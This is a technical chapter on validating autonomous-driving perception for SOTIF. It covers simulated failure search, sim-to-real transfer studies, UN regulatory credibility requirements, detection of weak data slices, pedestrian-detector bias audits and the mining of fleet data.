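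*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method for generating sensor noise that leads to collisions. Up to 21.34% of the diffusion model's samples caused a collision. In one traffic scenario, the cross-entropy method produced a higher share of collisions, but it generated too many of a rare kind and too few of two others. A method can therefore produce a high share of failures while misrepresenting how often each kind occurs. The researchers could check this only because random simulations had also produced enough failures for comparison, which would take many more simulations for a system that rarely fails.

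Language models can propose whole scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) presents a system that does this on a laptop. One language model receives a description of the robot, its surroundings and its safety requirements, and writes scenarios as structured text. A second model criticises them, and the first revises them. A simulator then runs each scenario 50 times. If the robot succeeds in at most 45 runs, collides more than 24 times or reaches too few of its targets, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it must write different ones.

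Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot with a simple lidar. The robot had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles, so the results provide little evidence about road perception. They compared 512 scenarios from the language models with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs with one random generator and 79.6% with the other. It succeeded less often and collided more in the language models' scenarios.

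However, the language models usually used the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random generators varied both numbers. A random generator that always used the maximum might have done just as well, but Hodge and colleagues didn't test one or compare their system with any of the search methods above.

They also use the language model's descriptions to identify triggering conditions. For example, two of the worst scenarios had "dense clusters of obstacles near the agent's starting point". But the model wrote these descriptions before the robot failed, so they are hypotheses about the cause. To confirm that a cluster caused a failure, a tester would have to remove the cluster, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the robot succeeds.

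### When a failure looks implausible

Engineers may dismiss a simulated failure because they think it could never happen, and they are sometimes right. A search that only minimises ρ can return implausible scenarios, such as a snowstorm in July, or failures caused by an error in the simulator. Limiting the parameters to the ODD and excluding impossible combinations removes some of these cases. Adaptive stress testing goes further by penalising improbable disturbances.

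But the probabilities can be wrong. In a simpler experiment by Delecki and colleagues, each lidar point on a turning car had an independent 10% chance of disappearing. Their search found that removing 15 points from the front of the car at one moment turned its detected heading by almost 180 degrees. The adversarial attack removed 112 points. Under this model, each additional missing point makes a disturbance nine times less likely, so the disturbance found by the search is much more likely than the one found by the attack.

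On a real road, neighbouring points often disappear together. Under the independence assumption, the chance of losing 15 particular points is 0.1¹⁵, or 1 in a quadrillion. If a film of water on the bodywork deflects the laser from that whole area in one encounter in 1,000, the same loss is a trillion times more likely. Before discarding a failure as implausible, an analyst should therefore check whether a single physical cause could produce the entire disturbance. (The next section covers how far simulated failures also occur on the road.)

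## How far simulated perception tests carry over to the road

A simulated collision matters to a SOTIF analyst only if the same circumstances would also endanger a real car. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a system's behaviour on simulated input and on the corresponding real input. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains two ways this gap can mislead developers. If the simulator is less demanding than the road, it misses failures that occur in reality and gives developers false confidence. A simulator with faults of its own can also raise false alarms, so engineers spend time on failures that no real car would have.

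Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real-world tests. In 76% of them, researchers tried to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, road users and sensor data more realistic. Only 61 studies reported measurements from more than one of four categories: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. There is therefore much more evidence that simulated images have improved than that better images make test results more accurate.

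### Appearance, content and behaviour

The *appearance gap* is the difference in light, texture and sensor noise between simulated and real images. If the simulation omits stray light in the camera lens, the detector finds a cyclist in front of a low sun whom glare would hide in a real image. Conversely, the detector may miss a simulated pedestrian because their coat is smoother than any real fabric.

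The *content gap* is the difference between the objects and arrangements that occur in simulation and those that occur on the road. If a simulator's library has no wheelchair users, its tests can't show that the detector misses them. A random scenario generator might place lorries at angles that no driver could reach, and a detector that misses those lorries has not failed in any situation it will meet on the road.

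The *behaviour gap* is the difference between how simulated and real road users react. When a car mistakes a road sign for an obstacle and brakes hard, the danger is that a van behind will hit it. If the simulated van driver always brakes instantly, the false detection never causes a collision in the test. If the van only replays a recorded path, it may hit the car even though a real driver would have had time to stop.

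These gaps are hard to separate in practice. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares the performance of BEVFormer, a camera-based detector, on simulated scenes and on the real-world dataset nuScenes, with the simulated sensors set up to match the real ones. It attributes the lower performance mainly to the sensor data and less to the surroundings, but the two sets don't show the same places, so this division is partly judgement. The paper also points out that detectors lose accuracy when they are moved between two real cars with different sensors. A developer should therefore compare the sim-to-real gap with this gap between real cars before blaming the simulator.

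### Ways to produce sensor data

A game engine such as the one in the CARLA driving simulator draws each image from three-dimensional models, so testers can put any object they have a model for anywhere, in any light, and know exactly where it is. The weak point is how closely the simulated images resemble real ones. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) examines CARLA's simulation of an event camera, a sensor that reports changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. Detectors trained only on the simulated output did poorly on real data, but improved markedly when their training included even small amounts of real data.

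A generative network can restyle simulated images to look more like photographs. Using restyled CARLA scenes as training data, *NeuralSRender* (2026) raised a detector's average precision on real images from 35.1% to 40.6%, under a loose requirement for how closely predicted boxes must fit the objects. A few distorted pedestrians do little harm in training, but in a test, even one pedestrian whom the network has blurred into the background can be recorded as a detector failure when the restyling is at fault.

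Physics-based sensor models calculate the signal itself, for example with the lidar equation. They suit triggering conditions that can be expressed as physical quantities, such as visibility in metres or the reflectivity of paint. They leave out any effect missing from the equations, and they need measured properties for each material. Spray is an example, because its density depends on tyres, speed and water depth. One study in Lambertenghi and colleagues' collection calibrates simulated lidar and spray with real measurements.

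Adding weather to recorded data preserves the clutter of a real street. But the added rain doesn't wet the road or make drivers slow down or turn on their headlights, and the car can't leave its recorded path.

*Neural reconstruction* loosens that last restriction. A common type, the *neural radiance field* (NeRF), is a network that learns the colour and density of each point in a scene from many pictures, and can then draw the scene from new positions. Testers can shift the car a little, or move and remove other vehicles. Weather and light are much harder to change, because the network learns the colours as they looked during recording. *DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) lists variable weather and lighting, and objects that briefly block the view, as challenges for the method.

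The *generative world models* of 2025 and 2026 are networks that produce driving video from inputs such as a road layout or a text description. They can attempt any condition that can be described, but no equation constrains the output to be correct. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) reports a *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) of 7.07 for its generated nuScenes scenes. FID measures how much the statistics of two sets of images differ, and is 0 when the statistics are identical. On the same generated scenes, road segmentation scored 68.08 out of 100 and object detection only 19.67. These two scores are on different scales, and measuring transfer requires comparing each with the same network's score on the real scenes.

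According to *VehDyn* (2026), researchers at first judged driving world models by FID and its video equivalent, with some tests of perception or planning on nuScenes. The paper also describes What-If World, a benchmark that changes one physical variable in the prompt and checks whether the output changes correctly. This kind of test is more useful to a SOTIF analyst. If the prompt specifies thicker fog, for example, distant cars should fade before near ones. Even a beautiful video in which all cars fade equally would be useless for finding the visibility at which a detector fails.

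### Equal scores, different failures

Comparing a detector's average precision on real images and on simulated copies of the same scenes can give a badly misleading measure of the simulation's fidelity. Suppose a tester photographs six pedestrians and rebuilds each scene in a simulator, and the detector makes no false detections. Its average precision is then the share of pedestrians it finds.

| Pedestrian | Real image | Simulated image |
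|---|---|---|
| In the open | Found | Found |
| Pushing a bicycle | Found | Missed |
| Next to a parked van | Found | Missed |
| In a dark coat | Missed | Found |
| In front of a low sun | Missed | Found |
| 80 metres away | Missed | Missed |
| **Average precision** | **50%** | **50%** |

The simulated and real results agree for only two of the six pedestrians, although the simulation looks perfect by this measure. Two of the three simulated misses are false alarms, and the simulation reveals only one of the three real misses. An engineer who relied on the simulation would work on bicycles and vans and release a car that fails to detect people in dark coats.

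Counting agreement object by object can overstate how well a simulator matches reality when misses are rare. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in simulation and a different 2% in reality, the results still agree for 96% of them. The tester should therefore report the share of simulated failures that also occur in reality and the share of real failures that the simulation reproduces, both of which are zero in this example.

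A detector may give the same answer on a real image and its synthetic counterpart for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, describe a steering network that outputs the same angle for both images but relies on the lane boundaries in the real one and on an artefact in the sky in the synthetic one. If a tester added snow to the synthetic road, the network's steering might not change, even though the network would lose the lane on a real snowy road.

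To detect this, the method looks for a small change to an image that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels it has to alter form a map of the evidence that decided the output. The method computes this map for the real image and its synthetic copy, then calculates the mean squared difference between the two. A second version averages the maps over classes such as "road" and "sky", so an engineer can see which class gained or lost influence.

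Safaei and colleagues applied this method to one steering network and two segmentation networks, using street scenes from ten image generators. Neither similar images nor similar outputs reliably meant similar evidence. As a check, they also planted a known difference in evidence, which the method detected and a comparison of outputs missed. The maps are approximations that depend on the search settings, and they limit their claims to these generators and networks. Still, the result is a reason for caution about extrapolating from matching outputs to a condition that the comparison didn't include.

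### What transfer experiments found

For *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) reconstructed nuScenes drives with a method called NeuRAD. They held back some recorded images and used NeuRAD to render the same views, so every test image had a real and a rendered version. They then ran three object detectors and MapTRv2, a network that maps lane dividers, road edges and crossings, on both versions. All four models had been trained only on real images.

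The agreement score is the average of two comparisons. The first scores the detections on rendered images as if those on real images were the truth, and the second does the reverse. A score of 100 would mean a perfect match, but the score is not a percentage of objects. The map network's agreement score is calculated differently from the others.

| Network | Precision, real | Precision, rendered | Agreement |
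|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 (test in unfamiliar places) | 26.6 | 23.2 | 67.1 |

PETR and BEVFormer perform equally well on real images, but BEVFormer performs far better on rendered ones. The gap between real and rendered results therefore depends on both the renderer and the detector, so a supplier can't certify a renderer's fidelity for every customer's network. Agreement between real and rendered results also fell with distance. The test ended at 30 to 50 metres, depending on the type of object, so its results don't cover the 127 metres at which a car travelling at 130 km/h needs to detect a pedestrian.

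Lindström and colleagues then trained the networks further on images with artificial rendering errors. Afterwards, MapTRv2 scored nearly the same on real and rendered images (25.2 and 24.3), but its agreement was still only 73.9. This real experiment shows the same pattern as the example of the six pedestrians. The extra training also lowered PETR's precision on real images from 38.6 to 31.4. A car that uses the retrained network may therefore perceive less, but if the developer uses that network only in the simulator, the tests are about a different network from the one on the road.

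Agreement fell further when the simulated car moved sideways from its original path. For a retrained BEVFormer, it was 77.4 on the original path, 68.3 after a shift of 1 metre and 59.5 after 2 metres. No real images exist for the shifted positions, so some of this decline may come from the changed view itself, for example because a parked van now hides something. Rare viewpoints also explain part of the problem. With the cameras turned by 90 degrees, MapTRv2 scored 5.2, but training on rotated views raised this to 17.3 with the same renderer. The decline still complicates falsification, because a search for collisions tends to steer the car off its recorded path and into the region where the rendered images are worst.

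*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion for planning. A driving network trained only on real data scored lower on segmentation with neurally rendered views, but the loss did not appear to impair the information it needed to plan. This is reassuring about average driving, but it doesn't show whether the network would miss the same pedestrian in a real view and its rendered counterpart.

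*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares real driving with full simulation and with *mixed reality*, in which a physical vehicle drives among virtual objects. Structural similarity to real camera images, which equals 1 for identical pictures, was 0.21 for simulation and 0.93 for mixed reality. The simulated lidar was off by 0.108 metres on average and by 1.068 metres at worst. Mixed reality reduced the error by over 60% and also brought the vehicle's behaviour closer to real driving. A high camera score is to be expected, though, when much of the picture comes from a real camera. A virtual pedestrian covers few pixels and barely affects the score, although the detector has to find it. The typical operating range was also only 40 to 120 centimetres, so the numbers don't carry over to a full-size car in traffic.

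### Judging a simulation toolchain under UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet what UN News (2026) calls strict credibility criteria.

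An earlier regulation, UN Regulation No 171, gives a more detailed example of such an assessment for assistance systems where the driver stays responsible. Its Annex 5, available on EUR-Lex, covers the credibility of the whole *toolchain*, the combination of simulation tools that supports a safety claim. The manufacturer first defines the toolchain's purpose, its assumptions and how closely it has to match reality. How much scrutiny a tool needs depends on the consequences of an error and on how strongly the results influence the system.

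The manufacturer then checks the code and numerical errors, and varies the inputs to find out which matter most. Validation compares virtual with physical tests, using measures such as detection rate or when braking begins. It can cover a sensor model alone, the sensor in its surroundings or the integrated system. Finally, the manufacturer works out how uncertainty in the data, parameters and model structure affects the result, and adds a safety margin. The assessor may audit all this and run tests.

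The car in the earlier example needs 23 metres to stop. Suppose that, in paired tests, the real detector reports a pedestrian when the pedestrian is on average 3 metres closer to the car than in the simulation, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the developer adds a margin of 7 metres (3 + 2 × 2) and requires a simulated report at 30 metres, about 98% of the corresponding real reports still leave the car enough room to stop, provided the differences follow a bell curve.

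Annex 5 sets no general threshold for how closely virtual and physical results must match. The manufacturer has to justify one for each purpose. This is sensible, since no single number would suit both a lane-keeping test and a test in fog, but it makes manufacturers' claims hard to compare. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), participants in a May workshop on virtual testing in vehicle regulations still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

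GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal, made on 10 June while the driverless rules were being finished, that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each toolchain. For a SOTIF analyst, that documentation could be the most valuable part of the file, because it should show which triggering conditions the simulator was not fit to test.

### Fidelity for the condition under test

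A simulation toolchain can pass validation and still be inaccurate in the condition that matters most. Suppose a developer compares a detector's results on 1,000 real scenes with its results on simulated copies, and 10 of the scenes are foggy. If the results agree in every clear scene but in none of the foggy ones, overall agreement is 99%. A search for failures in simulation will then concentrate on fog, where none of the simulated results match the real ones.

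Lindström and colleagues' experiment has the same limit. They excluded night scenes and heavy rain because no neural rendering method for driving could handle lens flare and water spray at the time. Their results therefore apply only to daytime driving without heavy rain, even though glare and spray are among the main triggering conditions.

General checks of image quality don't establish that simulated test results carry over to the road. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) simulates illusions that disturb lane detection. Two driving models that process images and text rated the visual quality of 150 simulated and 150 real images as comparable. These ratings are some evidence about appearance, but they don't establish that a simulated illusion misleads a lane detector as often as the same illusion on a road.

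The developer can check simulated failures directly by reproducing a random sample of them under the real condition, on a test track with dummies if necessary. If all 29 failures in a sample reproduce, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such failures are genuine (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05). This identifies only false alarms. To find failures that the simulation missed, the developer also has to stage cases that the car passed in simulation. These tests are less appealing because they cost the same and mostly confirm that the car passes.

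For some conditions, there are no real data. The developer may then be able to validate parts of the chain, such as the loss of laser power in a fog chamber, and calculate the rest. Annex 5 suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible. Disagreement means that at least one model is wrong, but models that agree may share an omission, such as the film of water that makes a road surface disappear from lidar data. A world model does not solve this problem either, because it is trained on recordings, which include few examples of such conditions.

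Without real data, a simulated failure is still a useful lead, and the condition stays on the list as "potential". A simulated pass is much less useful and shouldn't be used to remove the condition from the list. If the condition could plausibly cause serious harm, the developer can rely only on remedies that don't depend on the simulator being right, such as a lower speed, a sensor that works on a different principle or an ODD that excludes the condition.

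## Finding groups of inputs on which a model underperforms

Recorded images from real roads can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to simulate, but only if the developer looks at more than the average score. Suppose a detector finds 9,500 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set, a *recall* of 95%. It finds 120 of the 200 people in dark clothing at night, or 60%, and 95.7% of everyone else. Those 200 people account for 16% of all misses, but they lower the overall recall by only 0.7 percentage points.

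A *slice* is a group of inputs that share a describable property, and a *weak slice* is one on which the model does markedly worse than on average. The 500 missed pedestrians form a group with a recall of zero, but *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a group chosen only for its errors gives the developer no new information. With a description such as "dark clothing at night", the developer knows which images to collect.

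### Searching labelled attributes

If the test data have detailed labels, the developer can make a table with one row per pedestrian, columns for attributes such as clothing, time of day and distance, and a final column for whether the detector missed the pedestrian. A search program tries combinations of attribute values and returns a ranked list of slices with their sizes and error rates. Nine yes-or-no attributes give 162 slices defined by one or two values. Twenty attributes with four values each give 76,080 slices defined by up to three.

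Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a program called Slice Finder, which begins with slices that have a single property. It compares each slice S with the rest of the data, R, by calculating an *effect size*:

φ = √2 · (ψ_S − ψ_R) / √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

Here ψ is the average error and σ² is the variance of the individual errors. If a miss counts as 1 and a detection as 0, the 200 people in dark clothing have an average error of 0.40 and a variance of 0.24. For everyone else, the values are 0.043 and 0.041. The effect size is therefore about 0.95, which is large by the common rule of thumb that 0.8 is a large effect.

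If φ reaches a threshold set by the developer, Slice Finder tests whether chance could explain the difference. It reports the slices that pass and adds another property to those that fail, for example changing "night" to "night and dark clothing".

Slice Finder doesn't subdivide a slice it has already reported. This keeps the list short but can hide the worst groups. If it reports "night" with a miss rate of 15%, it won't report dark clothing at night, even if the miss rate there is 40%. A SOTIF analyst should therefore search again within each reported slice.

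Chung and colleagues tested Slice Finder on tables of census and credit-card data, not on images. They corrupted the labels in randomly chosen slices and checked which methods found them. Slice Finder's search did better than a decision tree, which can't return overlapping slices, and much better than grouping similar examples without regard to errors.

SliceLine, a later program, ranks slices by a score that combines error and size. *AutoSlicer* (2022) uses a minimum slice size to shorten the search. If a slice is too small, every more specific version of it is also too small, so the program can skip them all.

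These programs can find a weakness only if the table has a column for the attribute involved. If nobody recorded umbrellas, no search will show that the detector misses people who carry them. Few driving image datasets have such detailed labels, and adding them is expensive.

### Letting a model write the labels

Gannamaneni and colleagues get the labels from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP matches each pedestrian to the best description from a fixed list, with entries such as "dark clothing" and "bright clothing". SliceLine then searches the resulting table.

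CLIP makes mistakes, and these usually make a weak slice look less weak. Suppose only half of the people it places in the dark-clothing slice belong there. Their miss rate is then about 22%, halfway between the true 40% and the 4% for everyone else. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate the true rate as follows:

e_S = (q · e_C − (1 − p) · e_N) / (p + q − 1)

In this formula, e_C is the miss rate among people whom CLIP places in the slice, and e_N is the rate among the others. The share of CLIP's "in" labels that are correct is p, and the share of correct "out" labels is q. With p = 0.5, q = 0.99, e_C = 22.1% and e_N = 4.6%, the estimated miss rate among people who are actually in the slice is 40%. If p + q is close to 1, CLIP's labels contain almost no information about who is in the slice, and the method discards it.

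The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. But both may make mistakes on a blurred figure in a dark street, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption doesn't always hold.

One test of the method used 202,599 celebrity photographs that already had attribute labels. An image classifier failed to recognise a person in 5.6% of them, often classifying someone in a hat as an "artifact".

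| Slice | Error rate with CLIP's labels | After correction | With the existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in hats | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| People in hats without a beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| People in hats who aren't smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |

The corrected search is better at finding weak slices than at estimating their error rates. Its seven highest-ranked slices included the six that are truly the worst, but two of the three corrected error rates in the table are far too high.

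Gannamaneni and colleagues then tested three models that recognise pedestrians. For a detector on BDD100k, a collection of driving images, one weak slice contained 14% of the pedestrians and had a corrected error rate of 22%, compared with 5.7% overall. For a segmentation network on Cityscapes, one weak slice contained 9% of the pedestrians and had a corrected error rate of 10.5%, compared with 1.5% overall. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of both models' weak slices. The third model's main weakness, on railway images, involved age.

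The findings about skin colour and age depend on inaccurate labels. In hand checks of 60 images per attribute, CLIP's label "dark skin" was correct for 55% of the people it was given to in Cityscapes, and "young" was correct for 42% in the railway images. The tests also left out pedestrians who covered few pixels, including many distant ones whom a fast car would need to detect.

The search covers only missed pedestrians, so it wouldn't find a road sign that a braking system mistakes for a vehicle. To analyse false detections in the same way, the developer would need attributes for nearly everything that can appear in a street.

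### Clustering images without labels

Other methods don't need anyone to list the attributes in advance. A neural network converts each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. An algorithm then looks for groups of images with similar embeddings on which the model being tested makes many errors, and a person or a language model describes what each group has in common.

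The methods differ mainly in the embedding. *The Spotlight* (2021) uses the final layers of the tested network itself. *Domino* (2022) uses a model like CLIP that represents images and text in the same space, so it can generate a text description of each group. PlaneSpot, from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), compresses the output of the tested network's last layer to two numbers per image and adds the network's confidence, according to *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023). Domino and PlaneSpot both fit a *mixture model*, which treats the data as several overlapping groups and estimates how likely each image is to belong to each.

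These methods could discover the problem with umbrellas, but their groups can be hard to interpret. On the celebrity photographs, Gannamaneni and colleagues found that Domino's top group contained 64% of all errors, too many for one property to explain. Spotlight's top group had an error rate of 92% but no description. The comparison favours Gannamaneni and colleagues' method, because they judged each group by its overlap with slices defined by the attributes that their method searches. A group with little overlap could still be a real weakness that the attributes don't cover.

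A group that is easy to describe can still mislead. Suppose a test set contains 400 people with umbrellas, and the detector finds 380 of them, or 95%, the same as its average. A method that selects for errors might return images of 20 of these people, including 15 of the 20 that the detector missed. A developer who sees only those images could wrongly conclude that umbrellas are a problem, because the method left out nearly all of the successes.

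### Whether people can use the groups

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people draw such false conclusions. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on the test photographs of a network that recognises everyday objects, one type of object at a time. For comparison, they made groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer-science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs, without knowing how each group was made, and described where they thought the network did badly.

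The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each description and found enough to check 136 of the 180. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on the class as a whole.

| Groups from | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

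Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot did poorly even though it had outperformed other methods on synthetic images with planted weaknesses, which suggests that such benchmarks don't predict well how useful a method is to people.

The students couldn't judge a description by how many of a group's photographs it fitted, either. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Three students described each group, and all three agreed on its meaning for only a quarter of the groups. The study is small, and its objects included giraffes and broccoli, so the percentages may not apply to street scenes. Still, the results give developers good reason to check every description against new images before acting on it.

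Newer methods combine the two approaches. According to Gannamaneni and colleagues, HiBug (2023) uses a GPT-based model to assign attributes to the images, and DebugAgent (2025) adds a search for weak slices. A language model may suggest attributes that the engineers forgot, such as umbrellas, but its labels need the same checks as CLIP's.

### False alarms among many slices

A developer who tests 1,000 harmless slices at the 5% significance level should expect about 50 false alarms. Suppose the developer also tests 20 slices with real weaknesses and detects 16 of them. About three quarters of the roughly 66 flagged slices are then false alarms.

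The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With a 5% level and 1,000 tests, a slice counts as underperforming only if chance would produce such a bad result less than once in 20,000 times. This keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real weaknesses in small slices very hard to detect.

A detector might miss 15% of pedestrians in one slice, three times its average of 5%. If the test set has 20 pedestrians from this slice, the corrected test requires at least 7 misses and would detect the weakness only about 2% of the time. With 200 pedestrians, it requires at least 25 misses and would detect the weakness about 86% of the time.

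The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices, so the developer accepts a few false alarms in return for finding more of the slices on which the model does underperform.

Both methods normally need the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder avoids this by using *alpha-investing*, which starts with a budget for false alarms, draws on it for each test and adds to it whenever a test confirms that the model does worse on a slice. Slice Finder risks the whole budget on each test and begins with the simplest and largest slices. This is efficient if the aim is to improve average performance. It suits SOTIF less well, because a rare group such as wheelchair users comes late in the order, when an earlier test that confirmed nothing may already have used up the budget.

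A minimum slice size also reduces false alarms, but it excludes rare groups unless the test set is large. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair and the minimum is 50, the test set needs about 50,000 pedestrians for the search to include wheelchair users. For groups already identified in a safety analysis, the developer should collect enough examples of each and test each group separately.

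Frames from the same video aren't independent. If 200 boxes show only four people in 50 frames each, a standard test treats them as 200 separate observations and greatly overstates the certainty of the result. The developer should count people or encounters instead.

The most dependable safeguard is to confirm each candidate on fresh data from other drives. The 66 slices in the example include 50 false alarms and 16 real weaknesses. About 2 or 3 of the false alarms would pass a second test at the 5% level, as would about 13 of the real weaknesses if that test is as sensitive as the first. Fresh data also give a fairer estimate of the error rate, since the search picks out slices that look bad partly by chance.

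### Children and skin tone

Audits that compare pedestrian detectors' performance across age and skin-tone groups use slices that people chose in advance, so they involve far fewer tests. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of street images. Two annotators labelled the age and gender of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. One of the sets already had skin-tone labels. In the revised version of the paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, some of the averages changed a great deal.

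| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Adults missed | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Children missed | 46.6% | 43.9% |
| Difference by skin tone | 7.5 points | 0.4 points |

The gap between children and adults is robust. In the first version, 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set showed a significant difference by age, while chance alone would produce one or two. The gap also persisted when the researchers reduced the number of adults to be closer to the small number of children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had earlier reported the same gap.

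The finding on skin tone that gave the first version its title did not hold in the revised version. It had come almost entirely from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with gaps of about 31 and 28 points. In the revised results for dry weather, YOLOX missed 4.2% of light-skinned and 3.5% of dark-skinned pedestrians. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports one analysis in which a model did better on darker skin tones on all but one measure. These results don't support a general claim that detectors miss dark-skinned people more often, though a particular detector could still show a disparity.

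The revised paper also reports that three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors no longer showed significant age bias in rain, but this does not show that the bias shrank. The average gap across all eight detectors was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather. The rainy images contained few children (the children's miss rates are all multiples of 5%, as they would be for 20 children), so the test was unlikely to detect a difference.

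Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children appear smaller in images. If so, a detector should do equally well on a child and a more distant adult who cover the same number of pixels. The result of this test would affect the remedy, since a higher-resolution camera would help with small figures, while more training images of children would help with unfamiliar body shapes. Pose and occlusion, which *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines as sources of unequal detection, could also contribute. For road safety, detection rates need to be compared at equal distance, because a child 23 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h needs the same protection as an adult there, whatever the reason for the miss.

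### From a weak slice to a triggering condition

A weak slice is a correlation in test data. Before it counts as a triggering condition in the ISO sense, an analyst has to show that the property defining the slice causes the error and that the error contributes to hazardous behaviour. Causal networks can adjust for other recorded factors. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) studies the causal question with simulated pedestrians whose distance, visible share of the body, number of pixels and 3D model are known. With such records, an analyst can compare pedestrians who differ only in the suspected property.

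In a more direct test, the tester changes only that property. Suppose the detector misses 30% of pedestrians in dark coats and 5% of the rest. The tester selects 200 scenes typical of the dark-coat group and runs the detector on each one twice, first with a dark coat and then with a bright one. The pedestrian, pose, distance, background and light stay the same.

| | Bright coat found | Bright coat missed |
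|---|---|---|
| **Dark coat found** | 134 | 6 |
| **Dark coat missed** | 34 | 26 |

Only the 40 scenes with different results are evidence of the coat's effect. If colour made no difference, the detector should miss the person only in the dark coat in about 20 of them and only in the bright coat in the rest. A split of at least 34 to 6 in favour of the bright coat would occur by chance about 4 times in a million, so the dark coat does cause misses. Across all the scenes tested, the detector still misses 16% of people in bright coats. The coat explains 14 of the 25 percentage points in the original gap. The other 11 come from something else that the scenes have in common, perhaps poor street lighting, and the tester has to vary that next.

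On a test track, the tester can dress the same dummy in one coat and then the other. With edited photographs, the editing itself may cause misses, in addition to the general problems of synthetic images. As a control, the tester can use the same software to replace the dark coat with another equally dark one. If the detector's misses increase, the editing caused the increase.

The tester then has to test the whole vehicle with a person in each coat. The detector might miss the person in the dark coat at 60 metres but find them reliably from 40 metres, which leaves enough room to stop from 50 km/h. Or lidar might detect the person throughout. In either case, the dark coat causes detection errors but hasn't triggered anything hazardous. If, with everything else equal, the car brakes in time for the person in the bright coat but repeatedly fails to for the person in the dark one, the dark coat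 is a triggering condition for that vehicle in those scenes.

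## Finding unknown conditions in fleet and field data

A search for weak slices can reveal a problem with dark coats only if somebody recorded people in dark coats. A company's *fleet*, the cars on the road that run its software, meets far more conditions than any test set contains, but the cars can't send back everything they record. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) cites a self-reported figure from Waymo, the robotaxi company, that eleven kinds of rare scenario, including flocks of birds crossing the road and out-of-control motorcycles, made up 0.03% of the data from 6.4 million miles of driving. If the share refers to distance, that is about 1,900 miles. Conditions the company hasn't thought of are harder to find, because it must choose recordings without knowing what to look for.

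### From a hard stop to a regression test

Suppose a car with driver assistance is travelling through a town at 50 km/h when a man crosses the road carrying a sheet of plywood that hides his head and torso. The camera's detector doesn't report him, and the driver brakes hard. The car saves a recording whenever the driver brakes at more than 4 m/s² while the software reports nothing in the car's path. Engineers call such a rule a *trigger*, which is easy to confuse with a triggering condition, but a trigger only selects which data to save.

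The car continuously overwrites a short buffer of sensor data. When the rule fires, it keeps the 20 seconds before the braking and the 10 seconds after, and later uploads the images, radar data, list of detected objects and software version. An engineer watches the clip and notices the plywood. But one clip shows only that the detector missed this man once, so the engineer looks for similar cases in the company's archive.

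Recent tools search driving logs using a description in ordinary language. *SMc2f* (2026) narrows the search in stages. In *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026), a language model turns the description into a program, runs it on the logs and uses the results to correct systematic errors. A vision-language model checks details that positions and speeds can't show, such as what somebody is carrying. The program searches tracks produced by perception software, which may have missed some objects. A search for pedestrians carrying boards could therefore skip those the detector missed.

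The engineer also has to search the images themselves. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) does this on a local computer and reports a marginal cost about 97% lower than that of cloud services. This figure does not measure the share of rare events that the search finds.

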